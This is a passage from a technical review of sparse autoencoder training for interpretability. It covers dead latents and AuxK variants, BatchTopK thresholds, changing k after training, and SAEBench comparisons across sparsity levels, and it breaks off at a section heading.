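Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar results on synthetic data. Their L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss, as long as they increased the L1 coefficient gradually, which they did over the first third of training. Their BatchTopK SAEs had problems with dead latents at low L0, even with AuxK.

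At first sight, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, found the opposite. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on image patches from the vision model DINOv3 and obtained these results:

| SAE | L0 | Normalised MSE | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.1 | 6.75 | 0.60 | 6,331 (38.6%) |
| ReLU, λ = 0.01 | 150.69 | 0.22 | 2,773 (16.9%) |
| TopK, k = 16 | 16.00 | 0.32 | 529 (3.2%) |
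| TopK, k = 32 | 32.00 | 0.26 | 472 (2.9%) |
| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 16.04 | 0.32 | 230 (1.4%) |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 32.12 | 0.26 | 191 (1.2%) |

However, Zhang and colleagues used AuxK only for TopK and BatchTopK, and describe no corresponding remedy for ReLU. The gap between ReLU and the others could come entirely from AuxK, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the activation function. Neither ReLU SAE has an L0 close to 16 or 32, either.

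The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK is fairer, because both had AuxK and nearly the same L0. BatchTopK had fewer than half as many dead latents at each k. This may be because the shared cut-off admits some latents that a fixed limit per token would exclude, like the third latent in the earlier two-token example. But the table gives only one count for each setting, on one layer of one model, and doesn't show how much the counts vary between seeds.

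### Why AuxK struggles at low L0

In the medical search study, the share of dead latents without AuxK rose from 4% to 29% as k fell from 256 to 64. Some increase is unsurprising, since a smaller k means fewer latents are active on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that AuxK doesn't always prevent this increase. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each, and the number of dead latents rose at an L0 of 15.

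The rise was larger for Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that trains nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input on their own. In this study, the parts were the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The nesting is meant to put general concepts in the early latents and more specific ones in the later latents.

Rare features can't explain these dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used synthetic data in which even the rarest feature was set to occur about once in 2,000 samples. They counted dead latents over a million samples, so that feature should have appeared about 500 times. A latent that never activated in those samples either wasn't tracking a feature or was outranked by other latents whenever its feature appeared.

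Many of these latents still activated occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for calling a latent dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, where small changes to the weights no longer help. The flagging rule may contribute, because a single activation clears a latent's flag and ends its auxiliary gradient. A latent that barely passes the cut-off once can then become inactive again and receive no auxiliary gradient until the full window has passed.

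### Variants of AuxK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made two changes to how AuxK handles the residual. The first, which they used for all their BatchTopK SAEs, reduces the auxiliary loss when few latents are dead by multiplying it by the number of dead latents divided by $k_{aux}$, capped at 1. Their $k_{aux}$ was 384, so 38 dead latents would give a factor of about 0.1. Without this factor, a few dead latents would add a large loss that they could do little to reduce, because they can't reconstruct the whole residual.

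The second change, for Matryoshka SAEs, trains each dead latent on the error left by its own group instead of the error left by the full SAE. Suppose the first 128 latents leave a squared error of 0.5, while the full SAE leaves 0.1. Ordinary AuxK would train a dead latent among those 128 on the smaller error, while the modified loss trains it on the larger one. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low L0, but some dead latents remained.

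Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a third variant, for latents with negative pre-activations, in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 128 on models that process both images and text, and found that many inactive latents had negative pre-activations. If AuxK applies a ReLU, those latents have an auxiliary activation of zero and get no gradient, so AuxK does not help revive them.

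This matters less when thousands of latents are dead, since the 512 highest-scoring ones will often be positive. It matters more once few are left, or for a latent that is negative on every input. Yao and colleagues considered three replacements for the ReLU:

- Using the raw pre-activations, including negative ones, was unstable. The dead latents' reconstruction was 7 to 14 times as large as the residual it was meant to match.
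- Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, equals about 0.69 at a pre-activation of zero. Thousands of latents near zero would together add a large constant error.
- A leaky rectifier keeps positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

They chose the leaky rectifier. Suppose the residual is (0.6, 0.2), as before, and a dead latent has direction (1, 0) and pre-activation −2. A ReLU would give the latent no gradient, and using the raw pre-activation as its activation would raise the auxiliary loss from 0.40 to 6.80. With the leaky rectifier, the activation is −0.02 and the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is about −0.012, so gradient descent slowly raises the pre-activation.

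There is little evidence for this change so far. Yao and colleagues built a synthetic case in which some dead latents were always negative and confirmed that the leaky rectifier gave them a nonzero gradient, which follows directly from the formula. They don't report how many more latents it revived in their actual SAEs than a ReLU would have.

Their other experiments show that additional training goals can kill many latents. Their full loss includes AuxK along with terms that align image regions with phrases. When they trained with strong alignment from the beginning, 3,371 latents (41%) died, even with a further term meant to spread activity more evenly. Far fewer died when they trained first on reconstruction, without the alignment terms, for long enough. After 2,000 steps of this first stage, 1,927 latents died in the second stage, compared with 142 after 6,000 steps and 56 after the complete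 first stage.

### How the definition changes the count

The counts in these studies are not directly comparable, because a latent that looks dead in a short test may be active in a longer one. If a latent activates at random on one input in 5 million, the chance of seeing no activation in N inputs is about $e^{-N/5{,}000{,}000}$.

| Study | Inputs without an activation | Chance that this latent counts as dead |
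|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 14% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million samples | 82% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 246,000 texts | 95% |

In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues use an even broader definition of "dead" that includes latents active less often than a small, unspecified threshold. Some of the 472 "dead" latents in their TopK SAE with k = 32 may therefore be active on rare images.

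The width of the SAE also affects how often each latent is active. With k = 32, the average latent is active about 150 times in 10 million tokens if the SAE has 2 million latents, but only about 19 times if it has 16 million. Gao and colleagues found that the frequencies of latents vary enormously around the average and that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. In a very wide SAE, a fixed window of 10 million tokens will therefore count as dead more latents that work properly but represent rare concepts.

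During training, AuxK would flag a latent for a concept that occurs once in 50 million tokens as dead most of the time. It would then train the latent on whichever tokens it scores highest on, which could pull it away from the rare concept. Gao and colleagues note that the window sets a rough lower limit on how often a latent can be active, at about one token in 10 million.

### Whether revived latents are useful

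Gao and colleagues report that large numbers of dead latents substantially worsen reconstruction, but reviving the last few per cent may help little. In *Mind the Tail*, BatchTopK had about 300 fewer dead latents than TopK at k = 16 and about 280 fewer at k = 32, but the reconstruction errors were the same to two decimal places.

Bouchacourt and Brison tested revived latents on document retrieval. They ranked documents by how similar each document's latent activations were to the query's, and scored the top ten results from 0 to 100. AuxK made no clear difference on the dataset used for training. On five other medical datasets, each tested at two values of k, scores were lower with AuxK in three comparisons and about the same in the other seven. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1, on a set of medical science questions at k = 64.

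This may be because reviving latents enlarges the working dictionary, which grew from about 6,500 latents to nearly 9,200 at k = 64. Bouchacourt and Brison found that, for sparse SAEs, smaller dictionaries generally did as well or better on unfamiliar datasets. The extra latents may therefore have fitted details of the training texts. The result comes from three seeds and SAEs trained partly on a search objective, so it may not apply to SAEs meant for studying a language model.

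The Matryoshka experiment is more encouraging because the modified auxiliary loss left fewer latents dead and the SAEs matched the known features better. Since the new loss changed the training signal for all dead latents at once, we can't tell how much of the better match came from having more live latents and how much from giving them a better target.

Some revived latents may also be hard to interpret, because AuxK trains them on whatever the active latents missed. That can be a concept without a latent, but it can also be noise or the side effects of badly fitted latents. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of each activation vector is unstructured noise, which no dictionary would explain well.

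Gao and colleagues also found live latents that seemed only to correct others. The ten most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. The less active latent of each pair never seemed interpretable, and they think it cancels spurious activations of the other. They don't link these pairs to AuxK, but if success is measured by counting dead latents, both latents in each pair count as successes.

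## Changing the selection rule after training

The selection rule has no learned weights, so anyone with a trained SAE can change k or switch to a fixed threshold. This is optional for TopK SAEs, but most uses of BatchTopK SAEs require a rule that treats each token separately, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

### From a batch to a threshold

After training, researchers often run the SAE on a single prompt or document, whose tokens have much more in common than those of a mixed training batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly activation vectors in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B stayed aligned with a latent's decoder direction some tokens after the latent had been active. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts that joined sentences from different documents.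 A latent for a document's topic can therefore score highly on many of the document's tokens at once, which is much rarer in a shuffled batch.

If BatchTopK treated one document as a batch, it would force the document's average L0 to equal k. A document with many strong activations would get a high cut-off and lose latents that a mixed batch would have kept. A document with few strong activations would get a low cut-off and admit more crosstalk.

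Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by estimating one threshold from many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent j on token i after BatchTopK selects from batch X. The minimum is the smallest activation kept in that batch, and θ is the average of these minima. After training, the SAE sets every activation below θ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This makes it a JumpReLU SAE, except that all latents share one threshold.

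Suppose the smallest kept activations in three batches are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Then θ = 2.0, and a token with pre-activations (2.1, 1.9, 1.0, 0.2) keeps one latent. The same token would have kept two latents in the batch with the minimum of 1.8 and none in the batch with the minimum of 2.2.

The threshold doesn't guarantee an average of exactly k active latents. Luo and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 20 and measured an L0 of 19.0 on Pythia and 19.7 on Gemma, using text from the same collection as the training data. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, instead choose θ so that the average number of active latents equals k on the text used for the estimate.

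### Swapping rules between trained SAEs

The July 2024 post that introduced BatchTopK compared the batch rule with the threshold on GPT-2 small. The threshold gave slightly better results, probably because each batch's cut-off is a noisy estimate of the same quantity. In the example above, whether the latent at 1.9 is active depends on the batch, although the token is identical each time. Averaging the cut-offs removes most of this noise.

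The post also reports a test that swapped the rules, applying BatchTopK to an SAE trained with TopK and TopK to one trained with BatchTopK. Both combinations performed poorly. Because the swap leaves the weights unchanged, it separates the rule's effect at inference from its effect during training. If BatchTopK were better only because it picks larger activations, it should also have improved the TopK-trained SAE. With perpendicular decoder directions and exact pre-activations, BatchTopK could not have increased the total error. The encoder and decoder must therefore have adapted to the rule they were trained with.

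Later measurements suggest a much weaker effect. Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and evaluated them at an L0 of 64. Replacing the TopK rule of a TopK-trained SAE with a fixed threshold lowered the share of variance explained from 0.8577 to 0.8511, which leaves about 5% more variance unexplained. For a BatchTopK-trained SAE, the share was only 0.0013 higher with the threshold than with TopK.

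A fixed threshold should behave almost like BatchTopK on a large batch, so these results are hard to reconcile with the poor performance in the post. The two experiments used different language models and dictionary widths, which may explain some of the difference. In both experiments, however, each SAE did best with the kind of rule used in its training.

On this layer, most of any advantage a BatchTopK-trained SAE has over a TopK-trained one has to come from the weights that BatchTopK training produced. BatchTopK is usually said to work because some tokens need more latents than others. If using a variable number of latents after training were the main benefit, forcing every token back to exactly 64 should have worsened the BatchTopK-trained SAE by more than 0.0013.

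Swapping the selection rule after training can't show how the weights learned with BatchTopK differ from those learned with TopK. BatchTopK training may have produced better decoder directions, or it may only have made pre-activations more comparable between tokens. Either change would make the SAE work better with a shared threshold, but only the first would give researchers better latents to interpret. Distinguishing them would require comparing the latents themselves, for example against known features.

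### Changing k on a trained SAE

A researcher who doesn't know which k to use may want to train once with a large k, then keep fewer latents for a simpler description or more for a better reconstruction. This requires what Gao and colleagues call a progressive code, in which adding latents from most to least active gradually recovers the original vector.

Gao and colleagues tested SAEs trained with TopK by changing k afterwards. The reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above the training k, as Makhzani and Frey had observed in their small autoencoders, but became substantially worse at larger values. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k.

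Because of crosstalk, an extra latent can make the reconstruction worse. Suppose an input contains $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ at strength 3 and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ at strength 2, and the dictionary also has $d_3 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which the input does not contain. If the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the scores are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.8. With k = 2, the reconstruction is exact. With k = 3, the SAE adds $d_3$ at strength 1.8 and the squared error rises from 0 to 3.24. Training with k = 2 gives the third latent no gradient on this input, so the input does not help lower that latent's score.

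The change affected downstream loss less than reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found a clear relationship between the two measures when they varied only the width of the SAE, but it did not hold when they changed k after training. Much of the added error probably lies in directions that have less effect on the language model's predictions.

Fixed thresholds of different heights were also tested in place of the TopK rule. Below the training L0, a threshold gave the same error as a TopK rule with the same average L0. Above it, the threshold gave higher error. This fits the crosstalk explanation, since a threshold that doubles the average L0 may triple the L0 on some tokens, activating many latents that training never adjusted for use on those tokens.

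In SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty, by contrast, error kept falling until every latent with a positive pre-activation was in use, and thresholds did as well as TopK throughout. Training with a low penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same L0 with a higher penalty. A lower penalty causes less shrinkage, and the later rule can still remove the surplus latents. A ReLU SAE can therefore get some of the benefit of a hard limit without being trained with one, and a comparison that evaluates ReLU SAEs only with their original activation function leaves out this benefit.

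### Training one SAE for several values of k

Multi-TopK, which Gao and colleagues proposed as a remedy, trains the SAE at more than one value of k. Write $\mathcal{L}(k)$ for the squared error of the reconstruction from the k largest activations. The combination

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

was enough to give a progressive code over the whole range they tested. With k = 32, the second term uses the 128 largest activations. Latents ranked 33rd to 128th on a token now get a gradient, although with only an eighth of the weight. In the crosstalk example, this gradient would lower the score of $d_3$ on similar inputs. Thresholds and TopK also gave nearly the same error after this training, so a researcher could use either a fixed or a variable number of latents per token. The cost was a slightly higher error at the original k.

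HierarchicalTopK, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, extends the idea to every value up to a maximum K. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the j largest activations and J is the set of values to train on, such as 1 to 128. The largest activation on a token contributes to all 128 reconstructions, while the 128th contributes only to the last. Training therefore favours putting as much of the vector as possible into the first few latents.

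This takes less computation than 128 separate reconstructions, because the SAE adds the latents' contributions one at a time, in order of activation, and records the error after each. In the paper's optimised code, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for ordinary TopK. Computing the error at only every eighth value of k worked just as well. Computing it at every 64th value made the SAE substantially worse below k = 128, though better above it.

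Balagansky and colleagues compared one HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 against separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for k = 32, 64 and 128, and against JumpReLU SAEs with several penalty coefficients. All had 65,536 latents and were trained on a billion tokens of web text. The single SAE matched or beat the separate ones at every L0 up to 128, whereas Multi-TopK does slightly worse than TopK at k. However, the HierarchicalTopK result comes from one layer of one language model.

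The ordinary SAEs did poorly when Balagansky and colleagues reduced k after training, perhaps partly because many latents almost stop activating. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th is rarely active once k falls from 128 to 32, so the dictionary is in effect smaller. Balagansky and colleagues counted the latents that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. The TopK, BatchTopK and hierarchical SAEs had similar numbers at an L0 of 128, but as k fell, the number rose faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for the hierarchical SAE.

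BatchTopK had an advantage over TopK when L0 was increased. A BatchTopK SAE continued to improve as its L0 rose from 128 to 512. Because BatchTopK uses different numbers of latents on different tokens during training, its latents are sometimes trained together in larger groups. However, few researchers use an L0 as high as 512.

Measurements of decoder similarity also support the crosstalk explanation. In TopK SAEs, the decoder directions of a token's active latents became more similar to one another further down the ranking, so later latents increasingly repeated directions already in use. HierarchicalTopK reversed this trend.

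The hierarchical loss may encourage latents that mix features. This can happen when k is below the number of features present, and HierarchicalTopK includes k = 1, 2 and 3 in its loss, although most tokens probably contain more than three features. The reconstructions at larger k may counteract this pressure, but these tests can't show whether they do, because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

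For images, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar method with fewer levels. It applies several TopK rules, with k doubling from one level to the next, and sums their reconstruction errors. One version of the loss gives more weight to the sparser levels, which improved sparsity without making reconstruction much worse. The paper calls the result a Matryoshka SAE, although a latent's level depends on how its activation ranks for each input rather than on a fixed place in the dictionary.

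### How current software sets the threshold

SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, converts SAEs trained with BatchTopK, including Matryoshka SAEs, to JumpReLU SAEs when it saves them for later use. According to the library's guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, this lets the SAE work consistently with batches of any size. The guide lists ordinary TopK as a legacy architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU instead.

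The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* explains that most practitioners avoid JumpReLU training because BatchTopK is so much easier. SAELens and dictionary_learning, another common library, both implement the original JumpReLU method. Researchers who train with BatchTopK still end up using a JumpReLU SAE. The remaining difference is how the threshold is set. JumpReLU training learns one for each latent, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think helps at high L0.

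Instead of making a separate pass over the data, some implementations estimate the threshold during training with a running average. If m is the smallest activation kept in the latest batch, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\theta + (1 - \beta)m$$

where β controls how slowly the estimate changes. Luo and colleagues start this average at step 1,000 of about 244,000 and use β = 0.999. With θ = 2.0 and m = 2.2, the new threshold is then 2.0002. The last 1,000 batches, or about 2 million tokens in their set-up, carry about 63% of the weight.

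The Kempner Institute's library Overcomplete switches from the batch rule to a running threshold when the user puts the SAE in evaluation mode. Its default momentum is 0.9, and if this plays the role of β, the same update would give a threshold of 2.02. The last ten batches would carry about 65% of the weight in the average. A short average follows the SAE's parameters more closely as they change during training, but leaves more noise in the final threshold.

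### How L0 shifts when the data change

A fixed threshold preserves the average L0 only while the pre-activations keep roughly the same distribution. The earlier token with pre-activations (2.1, 1.9, 1.0, 0.2) has one active latent at θ = 2.0. If all its pre-activations were 10% larger, it would have two, and if they were 10% smaller, it would have none. TopK would choose the same latents in all three cases.

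There seems to be no published measurement of how far the L0 of a thresholded BatchTopK SAE drifts on text unlike its training data. The closest experiment keeps the text the same and changes the language model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens written by the previous generation. They gave a control model the same amount of further training on human text. They then applied SAEs trained on the original model, unchanged, to both series of models.

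Models trained on synthetic text had more active latents per token than the controls in BatchTopK SAEs of three widths, and the gap grew with each generation. Reconstruction also worsened. Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs showed similar trends. A batch rule would have held L0 at k, so the BatchTopK result reflects the fixed threshold used after training. Training the SAEs further on each new model removed much of the gap in L0.

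In Gemma 2 2B, where Gupte and colleagues used only JumpReLU SAEs, L0 hardly changed at layer 5 but drifted considerably at layer 19. They trained each series of models only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the size of the gaps. The gaps also measure only the additional effect of synthetic text, because any drift that occurred equally in the controls cancels out.

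Their appendix includes a simple model of why L0 might rise. If pre-activations follow a bell curve centered on zero and its spread grows, more of them exceed a fixed threshold. The effect can be large because active latents come from the far tail of the curve. For example, an SAE might have 16,384 latents whose pre-activations all follow the same bell curve, with the threshold set so that 20 are active on average. A 10% increase in the spread would then raise L0 to about 48, and a 10% decrease would lower it to about 6. Real pre-activations may not follow a bell curve, and L0 would be less sensitive if large values were more common than the curve predicts. Scaling every input vector to the same length would also remove any change in its overall scale.

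Thresholds can miss their target L0 even while training is adjusting them. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs trained with random noise added to the pre-activations and a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% too high. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs stayed at their set L0 throughout, but the BatchTopK SAEs were still using the batch rule, so this stability wouldn't carry over to a fixed threshold.

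Researchers regularly apply SAEs outside their training data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents like those from the model's own training. It then applied the SAE to chat conversations in further-trained versions of the model, so both the text and the model had changed. With k = 64, the SAE still selects 64 latents per token on the new data. The constant L0 makes results easier to compare, but researchers have to check the reconstruction error, rather than L0, to detect that the SAE fits the new data poorly.

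With a thresholded BatchTopK SAE, a change in L0 gives some warning that the new data differ from the data used to estimate θ. Re-estimating θ on the new data would bring the average L0 back to k, but the same activation value could count as active in one dataset and inactive in the other. When comparing two kinds of text, it is safer to keep one threshold and report the L0 for each.

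## Language-model tests at different sparsity levels

Training a TopK or BatchTopK SAE requires choosing a value of k, though k can be changed afterward. Reconstruction error isn't enough to make this choice, so several groups have trained SAEs at many values of k and measured what else changes.

### A formula for the reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with different widths n and different values of k on GPT-4, and fitted one formula to the normalised MSE they reached:

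$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha}\, k^{\beta_k}\, n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k} + e^{\zeta}\, k^{\eta}$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the fitted constants are α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't contain n, so it is the error that would remain at any width. For n = 2²⁰, or about a million latents, the formula gives:

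| | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Term that falls with width | 0.157 | 0.100 |
| Term that does not depend on width | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| Normalised MSE | 0.356 | 0.277 |

Quadrupling k from 32 to 128 removes about 22% of the error. According to the formula, an SAE with k = 32 would need about 70 times as many latents, or some 76 million, to reach the same error of 0.277. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest SAE trained had 16 million latents. Extra width helps more when k is larger, because γ is negative. Doubling the width cuts the formula's first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

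Gao and colleagues had not expected to need the second term, since a wide enough SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the fits were clearly worse without it. To check whether unstructured noise in the activations could be responsible, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on pure random noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small. The error from noise would therefore look nearly constant over trainable widths.

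The formula holds only for small k. When k approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can represent almost any vector as a sum of its directions, so the error should approach zero. But the formula's second term is still 0.12 at k = 10,000. The constants also apply only to GPT-4. With k fixed at 32, larger models from the same family needed more latents to reach the same error.

### Explanations, ablations and probes on GPT-2 small

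Gao and colleagues also measured latent quality in GPT-2 small SAEs over a grid of widths and values of k. The best k was not the same for every measure.

Neuron to Graph explains a latent with token patterns. These patterns predicted a latent's activity best in SAEs with many latents and a small k, and the predictions got worse as k rose. Gao and colleagues then replaced each latent's activation with the value its patterns predicted, decoded these values and put the result into GPT-2. This degraded GPT-2's predictions least when the SAE was wide and very sparse, because the latents were easier to explain at small k and this outweighed the poorer reconstruction.

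The effects of removing a latent, by contrast, became sparser as k rose. For this test, they set one active latent to zero and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't alter the predictions. If v is the list of all these changes, the effective share of scores that the latent affects is

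$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary and T is the number of positions. The share was 10–14% for SAE latents and about 60% for single entries of the activation vector, which is close to the value for random changes. A lower share is better only if the network's own features have narrow effects, which is plausible but which this test assumes.

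Probe loss first improved and then worsened as k increased. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes/no classification tasks, covering concepts such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task they fitted a logistic regression to one latent at a time and kept the lowest loss. The regression uses the latent's pre-activation, before TopK is applied, so changing k can affect the score only by changing what the encoder learns. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than single entries of the activation vector. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy, and it depends on their guess about which concepts the model represents.

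### Dense latents at high k

These trends no longer held near k = 512, two-thirds of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. With so many active latents, an SAE can learn the directions that explain the most variance and use them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. It then reconstructs well without learning a sparse description.

To detect such solutions, Gao and colleagues averaged how often the 768 most frequently active latents in each SAE were active. Dense latents began to appear around k = 256 and were much more common at k = 512, where the curves relating k to error also bent and widening the dictionary helped much less. Removing a latent no longer had sparser effects, probe loss got worse, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

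Token-pattern explanations do not always reveal this problem. An SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 scored well on them, although its latents were active on a quarter of tokens on average. A rule that predicts activity everywhere is usually right for a latent that is active almost everywhere.

A small k doesn't entirely prevent dense latents. In GPT-2 small SAEs of various widths, the two most frequently active latents always tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end, while the other was active on about 35% and was stronger near the beginning. Gao and colleagues think TopK was probably cutting off their weaker activations. Every token has a position, but a latent for position is active only where its activation is among the k largest.

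### The SAEBench comparison

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more SAE designs on a wider set of tests. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All of them saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The benchmark has eight measures:

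| Measure | Test | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model and compare its loss with the loss when the activations are zero | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which passages activate it | Often worse |
| Sparse probing | Recognise a concept, such as a profession, from the most relevant latent | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
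| Feature absorption | Check whether the latent for a first letter misses some words that begin with it | Better |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero 20 latents to remove gender from a biased classifier of professions | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one class and check that only that class becomes harder to recognise | Better |
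| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as its language | Better |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives | No trend stated |

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU SAEs. (P-annealing gradually turns the L1 penalty into one that is closer to a count of active latents.) This agrees with the advantage over TopK that Bussmann and colleagues first reported. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences disappeared, and only p-annealing and ReLU stayed clearly behind. The selection rule probably matters less at high L0 because moving an active latent from one token to another changes little when every token already has plenty.

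Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs combine the BatchTopK rule with a loss on nested parts of the dictionary. They scored best on the tests of individual concepts (absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL) in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, although they reconstructed worse than BatchTopK and TopK SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for such hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption. The advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200. It was also absent from the SCR results on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents the tested concepts less well.

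The two designs share a selection rule, so the nested loss must account for the difference in their results. Absorption frees a slot for another latent, because an input can activate a specific latent without the general one. An ordinary reconstruction loss favors this whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a batch. The extra slot matters less when k is large, which would explain why absorption decreases at higher L0.

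TPP and RAVEL scores were best at L0 values above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one latent. The earlier proof that the correct dictionary isn't stable when k is too small makes this plausible. However, SCR is closely related to TPP and didn't show the same pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise between the eight tests, but this range isn't an estimate of how many features are active on a token.

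### Doubling k in BatchTopK SAEs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests on BatchTopK SAEs that differ only in k. The paper is mainly about how much training data an SAE needs, but its appendix gives full scores for k = 80 and k = 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The scores below are for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Higher is better in every row, including absorption, which is shown as one minus the share absorbed.

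| Measure | 16,384 latents: k = 80 | 16,384 latents: k = 160 | 65,536 latents: k = 80 | 65,536 latents: k = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| Absorption | 0.907 | 0.975 | 0.750 | 0.923 |
| SCR | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.261 | 0.202 |
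| TPP | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.619 |
| Unlearning | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.168 | 0.084 |

Doubling k improved four scores and worsened four, and each score moved in the same direction at both widths. The largest practical change was probably in the wider SAE, where absorption fell from 25% to about 8%. The change in loss recovered looks tiny only because the baseline, zeroed activations, gives such a high loss. For the narrower SAE, the share of loss not recovered fell from 1.3% to 0.8%.

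Ghosh and colleagues also trained the narrower SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, which gives some indication of how reliable the effects are. As k increased, six of the eight measures each moved in the same direction at all four amounts of data. The exceptions were sparse probing, which rose in two cases and fell in two, and absorption, which got slightly worse at 5 million tokens.

The results for Matryoshka SAEs support the SAEBench ranking, though the training text was different. With 65,536 latents and k = 80, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.433 on SCR and 0.980 on absorption, while plain BatchTopK scored 0.261 and 0.750. The Matryoshka SAE's loss recovered, 0.987, was slightly lower than BatchTopK's.

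Also in October 2026, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow tested a variant of TopK in *Shaped SAEs*, using k = 40, 80, 160 and 320 on layers 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B with two dictionary widths. Their SAE first transforms the activation vector with a learned linear map. Each latent then uses one direction both to detect its concept and to reconstruct it, and a second learned map turns the result back into an activation vector.

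On SAE Probes, a collection of 113 yes/no classification datasets, k = 320 was best in every setting. On the SAEBench probing tasks, it was among the best values but not always the best. These results conflict with the table, where sparse probing performance fell from k = 80 to k = 160, though not consistently.

Short training may also partly explain the preference for a large k. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues trained on only about 29 million tokens and used no loss to revive dead latents. With 16,384 latents at layer 12, 62% were alive at k = 40 and 81% at k = 80. A larger k gives more latents a gradient on each token, which should help most when there are few tokens. The result may therefore not hold for a plain TopK SAE trained with AuxK on hundreds of millions of tokens.

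### Noise between runs

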